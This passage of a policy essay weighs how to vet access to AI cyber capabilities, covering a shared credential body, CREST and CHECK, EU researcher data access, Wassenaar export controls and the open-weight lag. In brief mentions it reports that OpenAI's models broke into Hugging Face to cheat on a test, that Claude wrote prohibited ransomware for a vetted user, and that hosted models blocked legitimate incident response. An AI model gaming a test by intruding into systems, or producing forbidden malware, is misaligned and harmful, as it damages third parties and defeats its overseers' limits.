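Those exemptions don't help small users. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe argued that harsher rules on releasing models would affect how well startups and independent researchers can innovate for defenders. Licensing users could add to the burden if each applicant needed a lawyer and a year of business records. A two-person testing firm would have to stop paid work to complete an application that a bank could assign to its staff. But a public authority could charge small applicants less and accept a published vulnerability as proof of skill. Unlike Anthropic or OpenAI, it would also have no security product to protect.

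## The case for an independent vetting body

An independent vetting body would check applicants on behalf of several AI developers. It would not sell models, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, or answer to a president, as a federal licensing authority would. An applicant would prove its identity and record once and receive a credential that every participating developer could rely on. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI let such a body make its access decisions in 2026, but security testers already use shared credentials, and the European Union has tried something similar for researchers who want data from online platforms.

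### How a shared credential would work

The body would judge the applicant, and the developer would decide what its models may do for each type of user. The table shows one way to divide the work.

| Step | Vetting body | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Takes one application covering identity, purpose and the tasks requested | Publishes which tasks each level of credential unlocks |
| Check | Verifies ownership, skills, past work and security | Passes on any evidence of earlier misuse |
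| Credential | Issues a digital record with a level and an expiry date | Confirms that the record is genuine and current |
| Use | Checks the holder again at renewal | Lifts the matching safeguards and monitors activity |
| Incident report | Investigates and hears the holder's side | Suspends the account if necessary and sends the evidence |
| Revocation | Cancels the credential and tells every developer | Ends the access that depended on it |

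Suppose the hospital hires a testing firm that already uses Anthropic's models but wants to try OpenAI's on this job. With a shared credential, OpenAI would only have to confirm that the credential was valid, which software can do in seconds. The firm would also show its contracts and client references to a body with no security product of its own. That matters more to a vendor whose scanner competes with Anthropic's than to the testing firm.

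The incident report is the hardest step to design. The developer holds the records of what the firm asked the model to do, and the body needs to see enough of them to judge the case fairly, even though they may reveal unfixed weaknesses in the hospital's network. The body also has to decide what other developers should do in the meantime. If they all suspend the firm as soon as one developer raises an alarm, a false alarm could stop its work everywhere, but if they wait, a real attacker can move to another company's model. A sensible compromise would be for the other developers to watch the firm's accounts more closely but leave them open until the body has looked at the evidence.

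### Giving defenders a head start

In its 2025 report *Asymmetry by Design*, the think tank IAPS proposed a broader policy of "differential access", in which developers deliberately give defenders better access to AI cyber capabilities than attackers get. Under its three approaches, developers would promote wide access to the least risky capabilities, choose who gets riskier ones, and deny access to the most dangerous by default. Even for the most dangerous capabilities, IAPS wanted some defenders to have access so that they could prepare for adversaries with similar tools.

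The IAPS plan is mainly for developers and does not require an independent body. But someone has to decide who counts as a defender, and several developers could share that work. They would have to decide quickly, because open-weight models are only four to seven months behind. A defender who waited four months for approval could lose most or all of the head start.

A standing credential could avoid much of this delay. A testing firm could obtain one in January and use it with a model released in June, if the developer assigned the new model's tasks to existing levels. The body would need to examine the firm again only if the new model required a higher level.

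### CREST and CHECK

Security testing already has credentials of this kind. CREST is a non-profit membership body that accredits testing firms and examines individual testers. CHECK is a British government scheme in which the National Cyber Security Centre approves firms to test government networks and other important systems. Clients use both to choose a tester without having to judge technical skill themselves.

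Anthropic accepts either accreditation as a firm's independent proof for Red Team Access, so it already relies on checks that others have done. This is still far from a shared credential, because Anthropic decides on every firm itself. Even its own approval doesn't transfer between two Claude organisations at the same company.

The accreditations were also designed to help a client judge whether a firm can test a network competently and handle the results responsibly. An AI developer also needs to know whether someone might steal the firm's account or force the firm to hand over access. A vetting body could start with CREST's or CHECK's findings and add these checks, which would be quicker than examining every firm from the beginning.

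Neither scheme is fully independent. The government runs CHECK, and CREST's members are testing firms, which have an interest in who else may enter their market. Individual researchers can take CREST's exams, but passing would not make them eligible for Red Team Access. A new vetting body would not help them unless developers also dropped their rule against individuals.

### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

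Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data from the largest online platforms and search engines. For public data, such as posts anyone can see, the researcher applies to the platform, which does its own vetting. For internal data, the researcher applies to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. If the coordinator approves the project, it sends a formal request to the platform, which must provide the data. Coordinators are public authorities, but they show how access can work when someone other than the company decides who gets it.

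The public-data route shows why researchers might want an outside decision-maker. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that the European Commission found X accepted only 4.7% of requests. Bruns, a media researcher, noted on his blog that TikTok approved about three quarters of applications. The two platforms may have received different kinds of application, so the gap doesn't prove that X was unfair. But Bruns also wrote that some platforms demanded information well beyond what Article 40 requires.

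The coordinators' route has been fairer in principle but very slow. It opened in October 2025, and the coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission (*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). A Commission official told Brandstätter that nobody had obtained data by then (*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). The coordinators had still not approved any application by mid-September, according to notes on a conference talk by Bruns (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine*, 2026).

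Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe in *If at first you don't succeed* how they and a colleague were refused TikTok data for a study of paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied through the Dutch regulator on the day the portal opened. Almost four months later, the Irish regulator, which decides because TikTok is based in Ireland, rejected the application for failing five of the seven conditions. It found, among other things, that they had not proved their independence from commercial interests, met the security requirements or justified the data they requested.

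The team had also failed to prove that its members qualified as researchers. They worked full time at universities, but their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, assesses documents only in English or Irish, according to its guide, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. The Dutch regulator's assessment was only an opinion. Two members of the team had even taken part in a pilot on how Article 40 should work.

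Goanta and Iamnitchi blamed themselves for much of this. They applied before the regulators had published much of their guidance, and they thought strict safeguards were right for such sensitive data. They concluded that applicants need help from their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff. A solo security researcher has no such staff, so a vetting body that asked for a similar file would favour large organisations even if it charged nothing.

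Some of the delay comes from Article 40's design, which gives the Irish regulator most of the platforms and therefore most of the work. Approval is also narrow. Under the Law Reform Commission's revised text of the Irish *Broadcasting Act 2009*, the regulator approves a researcher for the research described in the application. Bruns notes that a study of several platforms requires a separate application for each, and that only researchers at academic institutions can apply. A shared credential for security work would instead have to cover many projects and several developers.

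A French committee shows that central vetting can handle more applicants. The Comité du secret statistique examines nearly 750 requests a year for access to confidential government data and covers 579 sources, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*. Researchers therefore don't have to approach each agency separately. The committee is now considering broader permissions with continuous checks on how people use the data. That would suit security work, where a tester's needs change with each client and the developer already monitors use.

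Unlike CREST, Article 40 has legal force, so a platform cannot ignore a coordinator's approval. The coordinator can also withdraw access if a researcher no longer meets the conditions, according to a legal guide on Mondaq. Platforms still have some say in how researchers receive the data. Under the detailed EU rules on EUR-Lex, they publish suggested arrangements for access, and the coordinator decides. AI developers could similarly propose security conditions for each level of credential and let an outside body settle disputes.

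The EU has designated ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act, so Article 40 of the act now applies to OpenAI. But the article covers data for studying risks to society, so it does not entitle a penetration tester to a model with fewer cyber safeguards.

### California's auditor laws

In September 2026, California enacted two laws concerning people who examine AI systems and the companies behind them, but neither provides for vetting the people who want to use a model, as the proposal would. SB 813 requires a state agency to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations" by 2028. AB 1405 requires a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and will then bar unregistered people from carrying out certain audits.

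SB 813 does not require developers to submit to an audit, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. SB 813 is therefore not a precedent for making Anthropic or OpenAI accept an outside body's decision about a customer.

The laws are more useful for showing how to keep a private checker honest. Under SB 813, a designated organisation may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must develop procedures for suspending or removing organisations that misrepresent themselves, have conflicts of interest or let their own cybersecurity lapse. AB 1405 lets members of the public report an auditor's misconduct, and an auditor can be removed from the register for a violation, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A vetting body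 could adopt all of these rules.

Legislators also weakened AB 1405's limits on auditors taking jobs with companies they audit. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit. An auditor who hopes to join the company later still has a reason to please it, as would a vetting officer who hoped to work for OpenAI or a large testing firm.

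Money can create a similar dependence. When the evaluator METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it used about $400,000 of computing credits donated by OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the senator's website. METR would have found the work harder without this help, though that doesn't show it softened its findings. A vetting body would need far less computing power because it would mostly check people and documents, but someone would still have to pay its staff.

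### Whether established firms would shut out newcomers

Professional network testers are well placed to judge an applicant's skill, but they may also compete with the applicant for clients. North Carolina's dental board shows how this can go wrong. By law, six of its eight members had to be practising dentists, and other dentists elected them. When salons and kiosks began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices. The board sent at least 47 letters telling non-dentists and their suppliers to stop, and the non-dentists stopped offering whitening.

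The Federal Trade Commission accused North Carolina's dental board of unfair competition. The board claimed immunity from antitrust law as a state agency. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the US Supreme Court rejected that claim by six votes to three, holding that a board controlled by active members of the profession it regulates has this immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not be a competitor itself.

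A body run by large testing firms could behave like the dentists without meaning to. Its members might sincerely believe that a self-taught researcher is unsafe and also stand to lose work to her. A private body with no state backing would not normally have the immunity the dental board claimed. A rejected firm might therefore be able to sue, but a lawsuit can take years, and a two-person firm may not survive that long.

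It would be better to prevent the problem when setting up the body. Testers could examine applicants' technical skill, while people who don't sell testing services, such as hospital security staff and open-source maintainers, held most of the votes on admission rules and appeals. The body could also accept several kinds of proof of skill, because a researcher who has found a serious flaw has shown more relevant ability than someone who has only passed an exam.

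### Who would pay

Certificates take money and study time to earn, and an applicant has to spend both before knowing whether a developer will grant access. A shared credential would save testing firms some of that money and time, but it would help a student or new researcher much less if the vetting body accepted only expensive certificates.

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives a rough idea of the running costs. It reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year to administer an earlier version of the auditor register. If 10,000 users shared that sum, each would pay $500 to $1,000 a year, which would be a trivial expense for a bank but a noticeable one for an unpaid open-source maintainer. Vetting could also cost more than keeping a register, because staff would have to investigate applicants and misuse reports.

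Developers could pay instead, since the body would save them work. They should pay a fixed amount agreed in advance. A fee for each approval would reward the body for admitting too many people, and a yearly grant that a company could cancel would give that company too much influence over individual cases.

### Whether developers would accept the credential

A developer might refuse to honour a credential even if the body had checked the applicant carefully. If the holder later attacked a hospital, news reports would name the developer, and few people would have heard of the vetting body. The developer has some reason to take part, since outside vetting could shorten its queue of applications. But it could still accept credentials from its best customers and repeat every check for everyone else.

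The law could require developers to honour the credential, as the EU requires platforms to honour a coordinator's approval, but enforcement would still take time. Samuel (2026) reports in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* that the European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, and did not accept X's plan to fix this until July 2026. Samuel complains that the Commission disclosed too little of the plan for researchers to know how X's new vetting would work.

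Forcing OpenAI to help someone write exploits is also a more serious step than forcing TikTok to share data. A researcher who misuses data can do real harm, but a working exploit can shut down a hospital within hours. A reasonable rule would require the developer to accept a valid credential unless it had specific evidence against the holder. The developer could suspend the account immediately but would have to give its evidence to the vetting body, which would make the final decision. This would let the holder appeal to someone outside the company.

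No private body could override the US government. CREST or an international successor could approve a testing firm in Poland, but an export control like the Commerce Department's June directive would still prevent Anthropic from serving it. Independence from governments would protect applicants only from political favouritism in the vetting itself.

### Who answers for a mistake

Splitting the work between the developer and a vetting body also makes it easier for each to avoid blame. If a criminal gets access with a forged client reference and attacks a hospital, the developer can blame the vetting body, and the body can blame the developer's monitoring. The hospital might find that neither accepts responsibility. Even if it won in court against the vetting body, a body with a budget of a few million dollars might be unable to pay for the damage.

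A vetting body that was liable for every attack by someone it approved would tend to refuse unusual applicants, while one fully protected from liability would have little to lose from careless checks. A compromise would make the body liable if it failed to carry out the checks it had promised, and the developer liable if it ignored signs of misuse. The body could insure its share of the liability, which would give insurers a reason to examine its procedures.

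SB 813 takes a similarly moderate approach to audits. A court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system may consider that an audit took place, but the audit does not settle the case. A court could treat a credential the same way. A developer that relied on one would have some evidence that it had acted carefully, but if it kept serving a customer whose requests had begun to look like an attack, it would still have to explain why.

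## The case for open access and punishing misuse

Supporters of open access think that nobody, whether a developer, a public authority or an independent body, should judge applicants before they have done anything wrong. They argue that attack tools were public long before AI models could write them, that defenders learn by using such tools, and that criminals ignore licences. In their view, the law should punish people who break into computers, not restrict the tools.

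In Engadget's *Weaponizing code* (2015), the computer scientist Sergey Bratus explained why defenders need the tools. "Exploits are proofs of vulnerabilities," he said, comparing a researcher without one to a physicist who reports a phenomenon without an experiment. Without an exploit, the hospital engineer likewise has no proof that her temporary protections work.

The point about criminals is a good objection to a rule that works only if users obey it, but a weaker objection to limits on access. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media in June 2026 that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not". But Anthropic controls Mythos 5.2 and can refuse to serve an extortion gang, whether or not the gang obeys any policy. The gang would then have to deceive Anthropic or find an equally good model elsewhere.

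### Three versions of open access

In the simplest version, a developer would sell its model without cyber safeguards to anyone who paid. The developer could still close a customer's account after a crime, but it might have little more than an email address and a card number to give the police.

In another version, the developer checks each customer's identity and gives everyone who passes the same tools, so a student with a passport gets what a bank gets. Nobody has to supply client references or prove their skill. OpenAI's April plan for broad access came fairly close to this, except for its most permissive model.

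Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compared Anthropic's vetting to the "know your customer" rules that banks follow. Banks verify a customer's identity, learn what the customer's normal activity looks like, and examine risky customers more closely. A scheme that checked only identity would omit the last two steps. Anthropic approved Helton, who does red team work, within days in April, and Claude then wrote ransomware for him, although the programme prohibited it. A criminal who did the same would at least have left the police a verified name, unless the account was stolen.

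In the third version, open-weight release, users run the model on their own machines, so the developer has no account to close and no record of what they do. Users can also remove the safeguards, and *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that research published in May found this quick and painless. But users can keep sensitive data to themselves, and nobody can withdraw their access.

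Punishing misuse requires finding the person responsible, which is easier with identity checks and harder with open weights. Someone who wants to rely mainly on prosecution therefore has a good reason to accept identity checks, even if they object to every other kind of vetting.

### The Wassenaar controls of 2013

Governments have tried to license attack tools before, through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. Each member writes the agreed controls into its own law, usually by requiring a licence to export the listed items.

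The Arab Spring revealed that repressive governments were using Western surveillance software to spy on dissidents. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) recounts how Britain and France negotiated the addition of "intrusion software" to the Wassenaar list in 2013. The members defined this as software designed to evade monitoring or defeat a computer's protections. It also had to either extract or change data, or divert a program from its "standard execution path" so that it ran instructions from outside.

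The members controlled the products used to generate, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology needed to develop it, but not the software itself. They meant the controls to cover the toolkits that companies sold to police and intelligence agencies, while leaving researchers free to exchange samples of malicious code.

In *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) objected that the arrangement's definition of intrusion software confused a technique with one of its uses. Programmers use Detours, a Microsoft library, to patch and debug software by changing how other programs run. BlackICE, an early Windows firewall, installed itself in much the same way. The arrangement's members had also put controls on tools that find flaws and generate exploits automatically, which researchers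 need to share.

In *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, Bratus (2015) argued that nobody can read a program's standard execution path from its code, because what counts as standard depends on what the programmers meant the program to do. The Arrangement's definition was written to avoid judging intent, but it therefore depended on intent anyway. If he is right, lawmakers can't reliably separate attack tools from other software by how they work, and have to consider what people do with them.

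Bratus and his colleagues did, however, propose controlling software that sends data off a computer without the informed permission of its user or administrator. That target was narrower, and because it depended on permission, it was closer to the wrongful act.

### The US draft of 2015

In May 2015, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its draft, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. Exporters would have needed a licence to send the controlled items to any country except Canada. The Bureau wrote that these items included penetration-testing products and proprietary research on exploiting vulnerabilities. It would normally have refused a licence for anything with zero-day capabilities, and it could have demanded an applicant's source code.

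According to Hinck, a researcher might have needed a licence to send any exploit abroad or to show one to a foreign national. A testing firm in Ohio could have needed a licence to show an exploit to a Polish employee in its own office. Commerce Secretary Lutnick used the same idea in June 2026, when he treated a foreign person's access to Anthropic's models as an export.

Martin and Willis (2015), who worked at Google, warned that the company might need tens of thousands of licences, because its staff discussed flaws across borders by email, in bug trackers and in person. Google had also paid researchers around the world more than $4 million for reporting flaws. They argued that nobody should ever need a licence to report a bug so that it can be fixed.

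Even some supporters of surveillance controls were uneasy. Privacy International had pressed the British government to act against surveillance exports, but it explained in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* that the US draft lacked clear protection for research, even though the controls were not meant to restrict exploits. EFF, a digital-rights group, thought limits on sharing vulnerability research could violate the constitutional right to free speech.

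Licensing could also have given officials leverage over researchers. An intelligence agency might have offered a quick licence to researchers who let it use a flaw they had found and waited a few months before telling the software's maker. Criminals could also have found the flaw during those months.

### How exemptions repaired the rule

The Commerce Department received almost 300 comments and abandoned the draft, according to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021). American negotiators failed to get narrower wording from the other Wassenaar members in 2016 but succeeded in December 2017. The department then took almost four years to publish its own rule. The table compares the two American versions.

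| Activity | Draft of 2015 | Rule of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a foreign software maker how to exploit a flaw in its product | Might need a licence | Exempt as vulnerability disclosure |
| Sharing exploit techniques with foreign colleagues while responding to an attack | Might need a licence | Exempt as incident response |
| Exporting a penetration-testing product that uses intrusion software | Licence for every country except Canada | No licence for most destinations |
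| Exporting software that only delivers basic updates | Within the definition on a strict reading | Expressly excluded |
| Exporting a controlled tool while knowing that someone will use it to break in | Licence for every country except Canada | Exception for most destinations does not apply |

The Christian Science Monitor reported that an automatic update to Google's Chrome browser could have met the strict definition until officials clarified what they meant.

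The 2021 rule permits most exports through an exception for authorised cybersecurity work. The exception excludes certain governments and some users in particular countries. It also excludes exports if the sender has reason to know that someone will use the item on a computer system without the owner's permission. Publicly available software is generally outside the export rules.

The exemptions made the rule more complicated. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) described the exception as so dependent on the facts of each case that it would help with only a narrow subset of exports. Mayer Brown (2022) reported one commenter's complaint that exporters would have to check whether a bug bounty hunter worked for a government before talking to them. The Bureau kept the requirement because it wanted to stop people from obtaining the tools on behalf of governments it distrusted.

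This history partly supports the argument for punishing acts rather than restricting tools. The 2013 drafters defined the tools by what the code did, and their definition covered a great deal of defensive work. The later rule improved on this by taking purpose, permission and the recipient into account. But the United States kept licensing, and checking who the recipient is amounts to a kind of vetting.

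There is little evidence about whether the controls worked. The EU had intrusion software on its control list from 2015, and Hinck noted that revelations continued about European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators. Some of those sales may have predated the control or been licensed under it. It is also uncertain whether the critics' worst predictions would have come true, because the 2015 draft never took effect.

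Export officials also had less control than an AI company has, because they had to decide about a tool before the seller exported it. OpenAI can watch how a customer uses its model and stop serving them, which makes it more practical to respond to what people do. But its automated filters still have Bratus' problem of judging intent from text.

### When the tool also supplies the skill

Older attack tools required some skill to use. Someone who downloaded an exploit still had to find a vulnerable machine, adapt the code to it, and work out what to do once inside. A capable model can do much of this itself, as AISI's December test of GPT-6.2 Astra showed. Giving everyone a model like that could enable people who want to attack but lack the skill to do so competently.

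Prosecution might not keep up if more people carry out attacks. As an invented example, suppose the police can bring 100 hackers to court each year. If 1,000 people are carrying out attacks, each has a one-in-ten chance of facing trial. If the number rises to 5,000 and the police do not expand, the chance falls to one in fifty. The same penalty could then deter much less, even though the law has not changed. AI may help investigators too, but they still need courts, evidence and often the cooperation of other countries.

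Scattered Spider, a loose network of mostly young hackers, shows how slow deterrence can be. The US Justice Department links it to more than 100 intrusions and more than $100 million in ransom payments. In July 2026, a British court sentenced two members, aged 18 and 20, to five and a half years each for a 2024 attack on London's transport authority. Uren reports that Allison Nixon, an expert on juvenile cybercrime, said the FBI does not arrest juveniles and that teenagers with no concept of the future are hard to deter.

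The case offers less evidence about what AI adds. The group's main skill was persuading help-desk staff to reset people's login details, so limits on exploit development would not have stopped much of its work. Uren also hoped the recent arrests would quiet the group for a while, which suggests punishment can work eventually.

Criminal penalties are also a poor answer to accidents. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July to cheat on a test, and nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack. Prison can't deter a model, although the threat of a lawsuit might make its developer test more carefully.

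### More defenders as well

Supporters of open access reply that the same model also gives defenders skills they lack. Their favourite example in 2026 was Hugging Face's response to that attack. After the safeguards on leading hosted models blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands, the company ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the model helped the company work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

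Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that open models let his company do this "without asking anyone's permission". He argued that open source was the fastest way to give everyone the capabilities that attackers already had. His company hosts open models, so he had a commercial reason to argue this, but the blocked requests were a real failure.

The incident is stronger evidence against blunt safeguards than against vetting. Anthropic's Defense Access covers incident response, so a company approved before an attack should be able to do much of this work. Even with approval, Hugging Face would have had to send attack data and stolen credentials to an outside company. It wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure.

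Whether the extra defenders make up for the extra attackers depends largely on how quickly people can fix flaws. Maintainers can search their own code before releasing it, and one repair protects everyone who installs it, but attackers can still exploit any system that hasn't installed it. The hospital engineer and the attackers both know about the flaw in her file server, for example, but the server will remain exposed until the weekend. Open access therefore probably helps defenders most where software updates itself, and least where organisations struggle to install fixes.

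### The open-weight campaign of 2026

Executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos joined the June campaign against the directive on Anthropic's models, Axios reported. In July, a broader group of companies signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which argued for open weights. The paper conceded that a developer loses control of its weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace. It still opposed a ban, because defenders would need models comparable to those of attackers and closed models could also fail or be breached. It warned that relying on a few closed models would create "single points of failure".

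Microsoft says more than 270 companies and organisations eventually signed. Google and OpenAI joined within days, but Anthropic had not signed by 27 July, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Many signatories stood to gain, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that run these models. Signing did not commit a company to open access for every capability. OpenAI was running Daybreak at the time, and two of the original signatories, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, had joined Project Glasswing.

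Uren opposed an American ban on foreign open-weight models, which he considered cheap, private and useful for security work. But those models were only months behind the leading models, and he expected that they would soon be capable of attacks like the one on Hugging Face and that someone would remove their safeguards. He also doubted that the Chinese government would tolerate open-weight releases for much longer.

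In August, the White House told American developers that it would not test their Chinese rivals' open-weight models under its new framework, according to The Straits Times. This was a setback for Amodei, who wanted mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. It also meant officials would examine some models that a developer could later switch off, but not Chinese models that nobody could recall. Officials may have had little choice, because the framework was voluntary and Chinese developers had no obvious reason to take part.

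## Whether vetting keeps the capability from attackers

An extortion gang that Anthropic turns away can wait for an open-weight model of similar capability and run it without anyone's permission. Vetting therefore protects hospitals and banks only until such a model is released, and only from attackers the gatekeeper can identify. Tests of AI models give a reasonable estimate of how long that protection lasts. Measuring how well a gatekeeper identifies attackers is much harder, because it may never learn about the ones it missed.

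### How far behind open-weight models are

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models. For each open model, AISI looked for an older closed model with similar scores and counted the months between their releases.

AISI ran two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, in skills such as finding flaws and taking apart unfamiliar programs. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

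The other test was The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete, in April. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older and not among the best at security. AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 but is too short for DeepSeek V4-Pro on long attacks.

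The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, and had since narrowed. But AISI warned that its result does not predict how quickly open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured. GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before those jumps. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

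A later test covered Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July and planned to make open-weight by the end of the month. NIST reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. Those models achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none.

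On The Last Ones, however, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, a little over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The best closed models completed it in six or seven of ten. The delay therefore depends on what an attacker needs. An attacker who could tolerate nine failures for one success waited about three months, while one who needed a reliable exploit for a modern browser engine, which ExploitBench tests, was still waiting.

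Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a more recent estimate. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Tests by two companies suggest a smaller gap for some kinds of work. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that the evaluation company Vals had models attack two simulated corporate networks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, with Daybreak's reduced safeguards, completed about 81% of the objectives, and DeepSeek's open-weight model completed 73%. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the models had to break into one company to reach another, and GPT-6 Sol completed 27 of 31 objectives to DeepSeek's 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol.

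This test is useful because it compares what a vetted user gets with what anyone can download. But Daybreak includes a stronger model than GPT-6 Sol, so the test understates what the programme withholds from attackers.

The security company A Security tested models on web applications in which it had planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, and did at least as well as five commercial models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The test included no Anthropic models. A Security ran the models inside its own attack system, which may have made up for some of their weaknesses. But an attacker could build a similar system, so a model's rank when tested without one may overstate how far behind its users are.

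Closed models have also improved. If open models trail GPT-6 Astra, released in September, by four to seven months, they will match it between January and April 2027, which fits the National Cyber Security Centre's forecast. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic will probably have better models to restrict. AISI estimated in February that the length of tasks models can finish doubles every 4.7 months. If that continues, closed models with that lead will be able to finish tasks roughly two to three times as long as open models can. Restriction could therefore keep attackers continuously behind, even though restricting each model is useful for only about half a year.

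It is less clear how much that helps. Help Net Security notes that AISI's December test did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Someone who already knows how to break into a network might gain little from a model twice as capable, while a beginner might gain a lot.

### What defenders did with the time

In May, six weeks after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Each partner counted flaws in its own software, and most details were still private because publishing them would have helped attackers. Mozilla, however, had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

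The same update reports 75 fixes for serious flaws in open-source software. Those fixes come from a separate project, in which Anthropic scans open-source software itself and reports flaws to the maintainers, so it would be a mistake to divide 75 by 10,000. The table tracks that project's flaws from when the model first flags them to when a fix is released. The May figures cover only flaws that seemed serious when the model found them or at a later check, while the November figures cover every severity.

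| Stage | Serious flaws, by 22 May | All flaws, by 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| The model suspects a flaw | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| People check it | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| They confirm it is real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| The maintainer receives a report | 530 | 5,087 |
| The maintainer releases a fix | 75 | 629 |

Of the 1,587 real flaws in the May column, the reviewers confirmed 1,094 as high or critical severity. Some reports went to maintainers without a human check, so the stages don't form a single sequence. By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without one and warned that these might contain false positives (Anthropic, 2026).

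In May, maintainers had fixed 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic said the share was low partly because maintainers were still early in the 90 days they had before it published details, and it expected many more fixes soon. By November, the share for all reported flaws was 12%. New reports kept arriving, which holds the percentage down, but time alone has not cleared the backlog. Even when a fix is released, it protects only the users who install it.

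Outside firms judged 94.2% of the flaws they reviewed in the November count to be real, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainer does not intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Maintainers can also disagree that a flaw reported by a model is a vulnerability. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's automated scanning service, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

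VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports the curl figures and calls the wider results "a staggering failure". VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. By either count, maintainers had fixed a small minority of the flaws reported to them.

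VulnCheck was less convincing when it took the rise in duplicates, from two to 1,670 between September and November, as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. Anthropic uses the label "duplicate" for flaws that turn out to match another of its own findings, so the rise does not show that outsiders had found them.

Other evidence does suggest that outsiders are catching up. Anthropic says the same flaws are being independently rediscovered more often as models improve, and it has shortened its disclosure deadlines as a result. For serious flaws reported from January 2027, it will publish after 30 days instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). If open models are four months behind, waiting 90 days for a fix would use up about three quarters of that lead before users began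 to install it. The shorter deadline puts more pressure on maintainers, some of whom had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic. VulnCheck treats this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. The low number could also mean that maintainers fixed the flaws in time, that attackers had easier ways in, or that other attacks went undetected.

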